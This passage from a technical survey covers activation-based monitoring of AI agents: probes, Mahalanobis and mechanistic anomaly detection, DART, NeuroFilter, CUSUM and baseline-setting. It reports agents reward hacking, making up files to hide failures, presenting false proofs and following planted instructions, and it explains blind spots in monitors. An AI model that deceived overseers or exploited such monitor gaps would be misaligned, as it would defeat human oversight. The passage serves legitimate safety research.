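To see whether drift leads to harm, the researchers had each model answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then sent it a harmful request. The projection in the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39–0.52, which accounts for only 15–27% of the variation. Models that started near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but those that started far from it did not always give them. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

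### A new request or a lasting change

The most important result for change detection is that the latest user message predicts the projection of the next answer much better than it predicts the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues made these predictions from embeddings of 15,000 user messages per model. The latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the projection (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in the change.

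The second figure would be low even if the latest message determined each position, because a change in position depends on two messages and the researchers used only one to predict it. If successive messages were unrelated, the R² for changes would be half the R² for positions, or roughly 0.27–0.39. Successive messages in a conversation are usually similar, which lowers it further.

A sudden drop in the projection may therefore reflect a new request that has no lasting effect on the agent. In these conversations, requests for a particular literary voice, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life all lowered the projection. An agent asked to write one advertisement in a pirate's voice could set off an alarm and be back to normal at the next step.

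The regression cannot show how much of the effect lasts, because the content of a message is correlated with the type of conversation. If a therapy conversation had slowly pushed the model into a lasting state, the latest message would still predict the low projection, because that message would also be about therapy.

In one case study, the projection fell when a user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, and returned to the normal range after several of them. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but in half of the runs it refused the next one. In another case study, a user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious, and the projection fell and stayed low. This may be a lasting shift, but it could also be a series of similar responses to similar messages, since the user never stopped repeating the claim.

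An operator can separate the two explanations in three ways. The simplest is to wait for an ordinary step and see whether the projection recovers, which takes time. A CUSUM with a suitable slack does this automatically.

The second is to subtract the effect of the latest input. Using acceptable episodes, the operator trains a model to predict the projection from the latest message or tool result, and then monitors only the difference:

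eₜ = sₜ − predicted projection given the latest input

If the prediction explains 60% of the variation in scores, the remaining variance is 40% of the original. For normally distributed scores, a lasting shift of a given size then produces 2.5 times as much evidence per step, so a CUSUM needs about 40% as many steps to detect it. The gain would probably be smaller for an agent that does only one kind of work, since its inputs vary less. The CUSUM could also miss an attack. If a web page contains planted instructions and the prediction takes them into account, the difference between the actual and predicted scores may stay near zero while the agent obeys them.

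The third is an experiment on copies of the agent's context. Suppose the projection is usually around 20 and drops to 12 at step 60. The operator copies the context from just before and just after the drop, adds the same neutral request to both, such as "list the files you have changed", and compares the projections for the two answers. If both are about 20, the request at step 60 explains the drop. If the later copy is still at 13, something in its context is having a lasting effect. Several neutral requests are better than one, because answers vary. Each should go to a fresh copy, since ordinary requests can return a model to normal, as they did with the insider broker.

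### Probes that score each step

Agents that work in a command line can do damage with a single command, so a monitor should ideally detect a harmful step before the command runs. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to do this on three small models. The agents worked on 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks, and the probes read the activations just before each action. On tasks not seen in training, the probes classified 95–99% of steps correctly, better than all the judge and guard models in the comparison. The lowest figure, for Gemma, is less impressive than it sounds because only 14 of the 86 test steps were harmful, so a probe that labelled every step safe would have scored 84%.

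The probe also seemed to predict harmful actions one step ahead. It flagged 12 of 13 steps just before a harmful action by Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 of 31 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But both sets contained only steps that came before harmful actions, so they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate of these early warnings.

The results are also limited as evidence about changes during an episode, because the harmful steps came from tasks that were malicious from the start. The harmful request was already in the context, so the probe may partly have detected the kind of task instead of an approaching harmful action. Some safe examples were refusals within malicious tasks, which makes this shortcut less reliable but does not remove it. In a separate test, the user's task was harmless and the malicious instruction arrived in a tool result. The probe did not reliably flag these cases, which are much closer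 to a real policy shift.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of early warning. The researchers tested an agent running on Qwen3-14B with tasks it could not properly complete, for example because a download tool was missing. The agent could admit this or hide it, for instance by making up a file. The researchers marked the first step that revealed which it would do and used only the activations from before that step.

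Their detector uses a learned measure of similarity to compare a new episode with stored honest and deceptive ones. Its AUROC was 0.894 when it used all the steps before the decisive one, and 0.904 when it left out the last seven of those steps. The two figures may not cover the same episodes, since episodes with seven or fewer of those steps would have none left in the second test.

The detector's AUROC was 0.512, close to chance, early in an episode and 0.80 after ten steps. The two groups' activations became easier to tell apart as the work went on, so the detector was not simply recognising which tasks tend to lead to deception. But because the detector averages activations over all the steps so far, it can make an abrupt change look gradual, as can the cumulative score in the investment-fund study.

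Coding agents can also cheat by deleting a failing test or writing the expected answers into the program. This is called reward hacking, because the agent earns a good score without doing the task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes that update their scores while the agent is still writing code. At the end of a turn, the monitor combines these scores with simple features of the finished files. Its average AUROC was 0.997 for distinguishing honest from cheating attempts at the same problem, and it added 8 milliseconds of computation.

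Jiang and colleagues labelled failed attempts as cheating too, which suits a monitor for changed behaviour because an agent that tries to cheat has changed even if it fails. However, most of the cheating came from prompts that permitted it. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 episodes contained a shortcut. The probes worked about as well on other episodes without the permissive wording, but no episode had more than three turns. The study shows that a probe can accurately score a single step, but a change-point test would have to track these scores through a long episode.

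### Readings within a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a probe can produce a reading at every token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this series of readings a probe trajectory and uses such readings to predict whether seven reasoning models will give a harmful answer.

Readings from single tokens were too noisy to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, they moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Pooling solved this. One method averages the internal values over all tokens so far, and the other keeps the highest value that each has reached:

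zₜ = max( z₁, …, zₜ ), separately for each internal value

The average AUROC was 0.925 with the maximum and 0.913 with the average, compared with 0.72 for the last token alone.

Both kinds of pooling work poorly over a whole episode. After 200 steps of equal length, a new step contributes only 1/201 of the average. A running maximum keeps the highest value so far, so a suspicious moment at step 5 can still affect the reading at step 300. It is safer to pool over the tokens within each step, as Lu and colleagues did with each turn, and to combine the steps using the change-point test.

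Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, including its trend and how much it fluctuated. This added 21.7 points on average where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, but helped little where the probe already worked well. Some of the improvement can come from new labels. On one dataset, the ordinary probe for Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.726. A trajectory classifier trained on the probe's original data reached 0.810, and one trained on the new dataset reached 0.894.

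In 3–12% of cases, the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. A judge that reads only the reasoning would tend to miss these cases. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught about 40% of these cases, and the shape of the trajectory made no clear difference.

### Following reward hacking and emotions through a task

A direction can separate two kinds of model very well and still be a poor predictor of what an agent will do next. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) derives a reward-hacking score from a classifier trained to distinguish two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. The classifier reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

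Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, then followed this score through the steps of agents in a text-based household game. The game offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. Five versions of a Qwen model differed in how much of their fine-tuning data showed reward hacking:

| Reward hacking in fine-tuning data | Average activation score | Steps in which the agent chose the easy grader |
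|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| All | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated, and did so less often than the version with the lowest score. The score's AUROC for predicting a cheating action at the next step was 0.769. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest scores would catch 68% of cheating actions, but these are so rare that only about one flag in 12 would be correct. For bad actions in general, including invalid ones, the AUROC was 0.565. It rose to 0.667 when the predictor also used token entropy and facts about the situation, such as the previous action.

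Wilhelm and Kao found no consistent rise in the score just before risky actions. They conclude that the score reflects a tendency, which leads to action only when the situation allows it. A monitor that waits for the score to jump could therefore miss an agent that scores high all along and cheats as soon as it gets the chance.

Emotion directions raise a different problem, because a signal such as "desperate" can fall when the model gives up on honest attempts. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tracks directions for emotion concepts, which researchers derived from stories about 171 emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses an episode in which the model had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" signal rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when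 it doubted the trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" signals then increased as it presented a false proof.

An alarm for high desperation would have gone off during the honest work and stopped when the cheating began. A test that also looks for drops might detect the switch to cheating, but the signal would presumably drop in the same way if the model found a correct proof.

The system card treats such results as evidence that negative emotion may drive bad behaviour. Peiris argues that the directions may instead track the model's situation, such as having no way forward and then finding one. In experiments on an earlier Claude model, adding the desperation direction increased reward hacking, which supports a causal role. But adding a direction that only overlaps with the real cause could have the same effect, and the model's text in those experiments showed no sign of desperation. For monitoring,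 this dispute matters less than the fact that desperation came before reward hacking, while adding positive emotions made destructive actions more common. A limit on negative emotion alone would therefore not cover both failures.

### Changes the direction does not cover

In the two-number example, a normal answer at (5, 2) has a projection of 1.4. If the activation moves to (9, 5), the projection is still (27 − 20)/5 = 1.4, because the movement is at right angles to v. A real layer's activation has thousands of numbers, so it can move in many more directions without changing the projection. In ordinary chats, the persona differences that Lu and colleagues found explained only 19–34% of the variation in activations in total, and the Assistant Axis is just one direction among them.

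Jiao and Anderson measured this blind spot for two known risks. The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost at right angles, and each was worse at ranking examples of the other risk. Training on both kinds helps only with cases similar to the training examples. TACIT's basic probe had a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts safe and unsafe records equally) of 80.7 on six benchmarks when its training data included examples from all of them. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, the average fell to 62.6.

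Even a large set of directions can miss some kinds of behaviour. The Mythos Preview system card describes episodes in which the model hid what it had done, but reports no emotion readings for them. Other tools showed features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes measuring activations along the 171 emotion directions in the same episodes. Flat readings would show that these directions can miss one of the most worrying kinds of behaviour.

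Tracking more directions also raises the overall false-alarm rate. Ten independent scores that each raise a false alarm in 1% of acceptable episodes would together do so in almost 10%. Someone must still name the change and collect examples of it for every new direction. To detect a change that nobody thought to define, a monitor needs a score based only on normal behaviour, such as how far the activations move in any direction.

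## Measuring how activations move and how unusual they are

A contrast direction or a probe tests a step's activations for a property chosen in advance. Two less specific measures are how far the activations lie from those of normal runs and how far they have moved since the previous step.

### Distance from normal activations

Suppose again that a layer has only two numbers. In normal runs each averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Two new steps have activations of (13, 13) and (13, 7). Both are a straight-line distance of 4.2 from the average, and none of the values is unusual on its own. But (13, 7) is much more unusual as a pair, because one number is high while the other is low.

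The Mahalanobis distance, which Dubey applied to telemetry, takes this into account:

d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here h is the new activation, μ is the average in normal runs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With two numbers, the formula becomes

d² = ( z₁² − 2ρ·z₁·z₂ + z₂² ) / ( 1 − ρ² )

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation.

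| New step | z₁ | z₂ | d² | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 13) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| (13, 7) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 22.5 | 4.7 |

If the activations in normal runs follow a Gaussian distribution, 29% of them lie further out than the first step, but only about one in 77,000 lies further out than the second. The calculation requires no examples of bad behaviour. An operator can also standardise d² and feed it into a CUSUM.

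This is harder in real layers. For a layer with 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has over eight million distinct entries and can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than 4,096 normal examples. Even with a perfect matrix, d² for an ordinary step averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of five standard deviations along a single direction raises d² by only 25 on average, which would be hard to notice, although a monitor that already knew the direction would detect the shift easily. Researchers therefore usually reduce the activations first, for instance to the few directions along which normal runs vary most.

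### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the more ambitious goal of detecting when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake, the cameras show the same picture for a different reason.

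This differs from looking for odd inputs, since a model can process an odd input normally. It can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way, as when a file named RELEASE sets off the repository agent's hidden rule. ARC suggested testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model, because the researcher then knows which inputs set off the unusual mechanism. It hoped that the same methods would also expose a model that behaves well in training only for strategic reasons. But the proposal depended on a formal notion of "explanation" that ARC did not yet have, so the practical work described here uses statistical measures instead.

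In an early test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of probes at every layer. They fitted it only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

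A detector could pass this test just by recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names of each type and kept the names in the test separate from those used to fit the detector. For the Mahalanobis detector, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. The detector's average AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. Averaged over all the detectors they tried, the AUROCs on four of the tasks were:

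| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had also learned to answer differently for Bob on the last two tasks, so the poor scores on those tasks are real detection failures. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the group behind the study, found that detection performance depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. They were closer together in Llama, so a model can evidently change its behaviour without its activations moving far.

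Running several activation-based detectors at once would probably help little. Johnston and colleagues found that two other activation-based detectors worked well on almost exactly the same tasks and layers as the Mahalanobis distance, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on how much each part of the model affects the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60 in the comparison they report, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

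### Checking which mechanism produced an output

Distance in activation space also has a security weakness, because an attacker may be able to make harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method needs a small set of trusted examples and works as follows:

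1. It creates many copies of the model with slightly altered weights.
2. On each copy, it measures the loss on every trusted example, meaning how improbable the copy finds the right answer. It does the same for the new input, using the original model's own output as the answer.
3. It calculates how closely the loss on the new input and the losses on the trusted examples rise and fall together across the copies.

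If the same internal mechanism produces both answers, an alteration that damages one tends to damage the other. A low correlation between the two effects therefore suggests an unusual mechanism. In theory, a backdoor must leave normal performance intact, so it has to rely on weight changes that barely affect normal answers.

The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with several types of backdoor, including models modified to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations. Those detectors failed on the modified models.

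The compute required would be a problem for an agent, because every altered copy has to process each new step. With 100 copies, that would mean 100 extra passes over the context. An operator might use the method to examine a step flagged by a monitor that uses less compute. The tests covered single inputs and mostly involved planted backdoors, so they provide little evidence about changes that develop over a long episode.

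### Comparing activations before and after new text

Subtracting the previous activation from the current one removes much of what stays constant in an episode, such as the influence of the system prompt. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this subtraction to detect instructions planted in outside documents. They recorded activations after the model had read the user's request, and again after it had also read a document. A simple classifier trained on the differences distinguished clean documents from poisoned ones with an AUROC above 0.99 on six models, even for kinds of attack absent from its training data.

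That work compared activations before and after one block of outside text, and its classifier needed labelled examples of clean and poisoned documents. An agent may read hundreds of tool results in one episode, and an attacker can spread a harmful task over several requests that each seem acceptable. A monitor then has to combine activation differences from many steps.

### DART's running sum

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, do this with a monitor named DART. The context arrives in segments. Each contains a new message or tool result, together with anything the agent wrote since the previous one. For each segment, DART does the following:

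1. It reads the activation hᵢ₊₁ of the last token at one chosen layer.
2. It subtracts the activation from before the segment, which gives the transition δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ. The starting point h₀ is the activation after the system prompt alone.
3. It projects the transition onto a direction u, which gives the score rᵢ = δᵢ · u. The direction begins as the average harmful transition minus the average benign one.
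4. It adds the score to a running sum, Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ.
5. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold set on benign episodes, and then adds a warning to the agent's context.

In this sum, all the intermediate activations cancel:

(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + (h₃ − h₂) = h₃ − h₀

The running sum therefore equals the displacement from the start along u:

Aₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

The final sum depends only on where the episode starts and ends. Several small harmful movements can add up to an alarm, but the sum does not accumulate evidence over time as CUSUM does. Suppose an agent's activations jump 10 units along u at step 60 and stay there. The sum rises by 10 and then stays level, so if the threshold is 12 units above the starting level, the alarm never sounds, however long the shift lasts. To make persistence count, an operator could use Aₜ as the score for each step in a CUSUM with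 a suitable slack.

DART's sum also never resets to zero, so ordinary movement can hide an attack. For example, suppose the contrast between harmful and benign transitions is w = (−3, 4). Each ordinary segment moves the activation by (2, 0), which scores −6. A segment with a planted instruction moves it by (2, 4), which scores +10. If the instruction arrives in the fourth segment, the sums are:

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (planted) | 5 |
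|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −6 | −6 | −6 | +10 | −6 |
| Running sum | −6 | −12 | −18 | −8 | −14 |
| Sum with CUSUM's reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

In a diagnostic run with Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that without the reset, the sum peaked on the first segment in all 40 harmful episodes, before anything had gone wrong. Ordinary segments also scored about −6 on average in this run. The sum's AUROC for whole episodes was 0.41, worse than chance, although the same direction ranked individual segments with an AUROC of 0.83.

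### Removing ordinary movement

A reset would fix the problem in this example, but not if ordinary segments scored above zero. DART instead changes the direction so that the average benign transition scores zero. If b is a vector of length 1 pointing the same way as that average, the corrected direction is

u = w − (w · b) b

In the example b = (1, 0), so u = (0, 4). Ordinary segments now score 0 and the planted one scores 16, and the running sum stays at zero until the attack. (DART also rescales u to length 1, which changes every score by the same factor.)

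Real transitions vary around their average, and an episode can still wander over the threshold without any attack. DART therefore also removes the directions along which benign transitions vary most. The effect on Qwen3-8B was large:

| Removed from the direction | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 33% | 0% |
| Benign average | 0.75 | 45% | 20% |
| Benign average and one main direction | 0.91 | 72% | 0% |
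| Benign average and 15 main directions | 0.96 | 78% | 0% |

These results come from the deployed monitor, so the first AUROC differs from the diagnostic run's 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also examined what they had removed. The benign average mostly reflected how far into the episode a segment came. The main directions separated tool results from user messages, and the next ones separated one tool from another. Segment length explained little. In two models, whose layers have 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, the top 16 directions held about 80% of the variation in benign transitions.

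The Mahalanobis distance handles the same problem by giving less weight to directions that usually vary a lot, without removing them. Removing them completely, as DART does, also removes any harmful change along those directions from the score. If an agent suddenly starts using a different tool, its DART score may therefore barely change, although the switch would appear immediately in its tool log.

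An operator can check for part of the problem without any examples of attacks, by measuring the average score of ordinary segments. If the average is far from zero, the direction needs correcting, though it may still need it when the average is close to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B the average was only −0.72, yet the uncorrected sum still peaked on the opening segment in 60% of harmful episodes.

The number of directions to remove must also be chosen carefully. On a set of conversations without tools, choosing it by AUROC alone led to a setting that ranked episodes well only because it reacted to the opening message.

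### Results on six models

Wang and colleagues tested DART on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, they used 40 harmful and 40 benign episodes.

The first benchmark, ASEval, inserts harmful instructions into otherwise benign episodes. Removing ordinary movement raised the AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 and the detection rate from 7–40% to 60–85%. The corrected monitor raised no false alarms on any model, but each model had only 40 benign episodes. A monitor with a 7% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms in 40 episodes about one time in 20.

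In the second benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each seem acceptable. DART detected every attack, with or without the correction, because every request moves the agent in the harmful direction. The correction reduced false alarms on four of the six models, to an average of 12%. The thresholds were meant to limit the rate to 10%, but it ranged from 0% to 28%.

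These detection rates count any alarm in a harmful episode, including one raised before the attack. On ASEval, 84–87% of the flagged episodes crossed the threshold at or after the first planted segment, so about one detection in seven was a false alarm.

DART adds up one score per segment, so it can also identify the segment that contributed most to the total. On five of the six models, this was a planted segment 78–83% of the time, compared with 22–30% by chance. On Qwen3-8B, it was 67.5%. An operator could use this to find the document that redirected an agent. It is less useful when the harm comes from a combination of requests rather than a single segment.

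The ASEval episodes averaged only 6.7 monitored segments, of which 1.8 contained planted instructions, and an episode of 300 steps could be quite different. The benign average mostly reflects position in the episode, and these tests don't show whether it levels off after ten segments or keeps moving for hundreds. Compaction would also replace most of the context at once, which could cause a large transition unlike any in the benign examples. Before using DART on long episodes, an operator would need to fit and test it on benign runs of similar length that include compactions.

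### Planted instructions and the agent's own misuse

DART's direction responds mainly to planted instructions, whether or not they are harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the malicious goal in planted instructions with a harmless one and leaving the rest unchanged. The direction flagged 98% of these cases, compared with 100% of the malicious ones and none of the long harmless texts without an instruction. This is acceptable if an operator wants an agent to ignore all instructions in outside documents, but it would cause many false alarms for an agent that has to follow the instructions in a project's files.

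The same method worked much less well when the agent misused a tool without a planted instruction, for example by sharing a confidential file. Its AUROC was 0.65–0.71 for the more capable models and near chance for the weakest, and a more complex classifier did no better. Wang and colleagues suggest that new instructions from outside visibly rearrange the activations, while a harmful tool call that the agent chooses itself looks much like any other call. An agent that drops a rule after compaction is probably closer to the second case, because nothing new tells it to break the rule.

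### Activation velocity

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, use a similar sum to protect private information. In one test, an agent may tell an insurance agent about a patient's latest hospital visit but not about the rest of their medical history. The user tries to obtain the forbidden details over several turns. The researchers define the activation velocity as the change from one turn to the next:

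vₜ = a(conversation up to turn t) − a(conversation up to turn t − 1)

Here a(·) is the activation after the model has read the conversation so far. They train a linear probe on velocities from malicious and harmless conversations, then add up the velocities' projections onto the probe's direction. The intermediate terms cancel here too, so the total depends only on the first and last activations.

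One experiment used 80 conversations of 20 turns each, half of them for training. NeuroFilter detected every attack in the test set within three turns on three models. It rarely flagged harmless conversations, although on one model it flagged 10% of them at the second turn. A harder test split forbidden requests into questions that each seemed harmless. The probes' accuracy on this test exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% on six models.

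Catching an attack within three turns is useful, but it is weak evidence that the method can detect a change midway through an episode, because the users were malicious from the start, like the tasks in Luo and colleagues' study. A better test would begin with 20 harmless turns and then introduce the attack.

Training on velocities rather than total displacement also made little difference. In a small comparison, the velocity probe raised one false alarm, while the displacement probe missed two attacks of a kind it had not seen in training. Das and Fioretto call this preliminary.

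Their results do show that such directions can be specific to a task. The directions for privacy violations in the insurance task and in a scheduling task were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of zero. A probe trained on general harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance task. Probes also became less accurate after the model was fine-tuned, so the researchers recommend retraining them.

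### The shape of the path

Other measures describe the path itself, including the turns that a displacement leaves out. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, use two such measures on the activations at the end of each turn's input. Their "temporal curvature" compares the directions of two consecutive movements:

κₜ = ( vₜ · vₜ₋₁ ) / ( |vₜ| · |vₜ₋₁| )

A κ of 1 means the activations kept moving in the same direction, 0 means they turned at right angles, and −1 means they reversed completely. If they move by (3, 0) and then by (−2, 0), κ is −1. The name is slightly confusing, because a straighter path has a higher value.

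The second measure, the variance slope, shows whether the activations are spreading out. After each turn, the researchers calculate the total variance V of all the activations so far, then fit a straight line through the values of V. For example, if a layer's activation is a single number that goes from 0 to 2 to 4 over three turns, the variance rises from 2 to 4 and the slope is 2. If the third value is 1 instead, the variance falls from 2 to 1 and the slope is −1.

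Liang and colleagues applied both measures to maths, coding and two customer-service tasks. In all six combinations of task and model, failed episodes had a lower average κ, but the differences were small (0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1). Successful episodes had higher variance slopes, although the difference was not statistically significant for airline customer service (p = 0.30 and 0.057). These differences between group averages don't show how reliably either measure could identify a single failed episode.

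Failed episodes were also longer, and a longer path tends to bend more and accumulate more variance whatever the outcome. The researchers tried to correct for this by taking one activation per turn and comparing episodes at the same turns. But an average over a whole episode still includes more late turns in longer episodes. If κ tends to fall late in every episode, this alone would give failed episodes a lower average.

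They then used the measures to decide when a customer-service agent should reason at length before acting. Average success rose from 24.1% without such reasoning to 39.6%, and token use fell by 11.2%. Reasoning on only the first two turns, or on every turn, gave about 35%, so most of the gain did not depend on the shape of the path. The 39.6% also uses whichever of the two measures did better for each combination of task and model.

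The variance-slope rule triggered more reasoning when the slope was high, even though failed episodes had lower slopes. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the rule identified failing episodes. The extra reasoning may instead have come at useful moments.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it measures | Examples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | How unusual an activation is | Normal runs |
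| Functional attribution | Whether a trusted mechanism explains the output | A small trusted set |
| Activation differences (2024) | Change after reading a document | Labelled clean and poisoned documents |
| DART | Displacement along a corrected direction | Harmful and benign episodes |
| NeuroFilter | Displacement along a trained direction | Labelled attacks and harmless conversations |
| Curvature and variance slope | Shape of the path | None to calculate; past outcomes to choose a useful threshold |

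Labelled examples make a monitor more sensitive to the kinds of change in those examples. DART needed only 30 harmful and 30 benign episodes per model and benchmark to fit its direction. Such a direction can work with unfamiliar tools. When Wang and colleagues fitted one on three sets of tools and tested it on a fourth, the average AUROC was 0.85–0.96, depending on the model. But the weak results on the agent's own misuse show that examples of planted instructions are a poor substitute for examples of other bad behaviour.

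A detector that needs only normal runs as examples could flag a change nobody anticipated, but it also flags legitimate work that is new to it, such as the repository agent's move from code to documentation. An operator who raises the threshold to avoid that false alarm will miss smaller shifts.

As a compromise, Johnston and colleagues also gave the detector unlabelled data from the new situation, some of it anomalous, and this improved detection modestly. An operator could do something similar by periodically refitting the detector on recent episodes, but this would help only once those included bad episodes, which is too late if the first one does serious damage.

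DART's correction uses only benign transitions, so an operator with plenty of normal runs and few failures could apply it to any existing direction, including the Assistant Axis. The same runs can also supply the average and covariance for a Mahalanobis distance, which might catch some changes that the direction misses. Both uses require normal runs that cover every phase of the work.

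## Building a baseline and setting the threshold

Every monitor described so far compares a score with normal behaviour, so the operator must first define what is normal. The operator chooses whose behaviour to use as the reference, accounts for the phases of the task, chooses the unit over which false alarms are counted, collects normal episodes and sets the threshold. A mistake in any of these steps can make a monitor useless even if its score is good.

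### Whose behaviour counts as normal

The opening of the same episode is the easiest baseline to obtain. It needs no past data and comes from the same model, tools and task. But like Adams and MacKay's method, a detector that uses it will miss an episode that is bad from the first step, such as one in which the repository agent never runs the tests.

*ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift, a change in the character a model presents, during a long coding session. The drift appeared at the first step in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by step 5 in Haiku 4.5 and by step 25 in Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.1 showed none in 1,500 steps. A baseline taken from the first 50 steps would have included the drift in three of the four models.

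A short opening also gives only a rough estimate of normal behaviour. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated scores of 0 or 1 and set their detectors to run for about 500 steps between false alarms. The delay depended heavily on how many normal steps came before the shift:

| What the detector has to go on | Mean delay, rise from 10% to 20% | Mean delay, rise from 10% to 50% |
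|---|---|---|
| 50 normal steps | 163 steps | 11 steps |
| 300 normal steps | 56 steps | 10 steps |
| The exact rates before and after | 44 steps | 8 steps |

A baseline built from the first 50 steps is good enough for detecting a large shift but poor for a small one. The monitor also can't flag changes while it is learning the baseline. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a detector that starts scoring at event 20. The detector scored 61% of events in sessions of about 51 tool calls, but only 10% in sessions of about 20.

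Some monitors keep updating the baseline during the episode, so the baseline can gradually absorb a slow change. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated an agent whose share of safe tool calls fell steadily from 75% to 15% after step 50. A score that compared recent calls with the agent's running history peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 within 40 steps, although the agent was still drifting. A score tied to the first 50 steps kept rising, but crossed its threshold only 206 steps after the drift began. The two scores use different scales, so the comparison doesn't show which would have raised an alarm first.

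Earlier episodes by the same agent are usually a better reference, because they can expose an episode that is bad from the first step. They remain valid only while the agent stays the same. Dubey's monitor failed after the model changed, and new tools or instructions could have a similar effect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running the same task repeatedly with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory. The differences between those runs show how much an unchanged agent varies.

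The past episodes must also be ones in which the agent behaved well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses only trusted successful runs to build its reference and set its threshold. Selecting for success can still let in bad behaviour, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule, as some of the retail agents in the PrefixGuard study did.

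A few bad episodes in the baseline sample barely affect its average. In a simulation in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026), a baseline sample with 10% bad observations moved the estimated normal rate only from about 10 to 10.77. The threshold is far more sensitive because it depends on the sample's highest scores. If 5% of past episodes contain an unnoticed shift, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and that episode may set the threshold. The operator should read the highest-scoring episodes and remove those in which the agent misbehaved. Removing episodes just because they score high would set the threshold too low.

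A different model can also serve as the reference, as GPT-4.1 did in the conversation study by Dongre and colleagues. This requires no history of the monitored agent, but models differ in many harmless ways. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool that looks for actions more common in one group of agents than in another, leaves the final judgement to humans because many such differences are legitimate strategies. A reference model that reads the same history as the agent may also follow the same planted instruction or continue the same drift, as some models did in Menon's handovers, in which case the gap between the two stays small.

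### How far an agent's habits carry over

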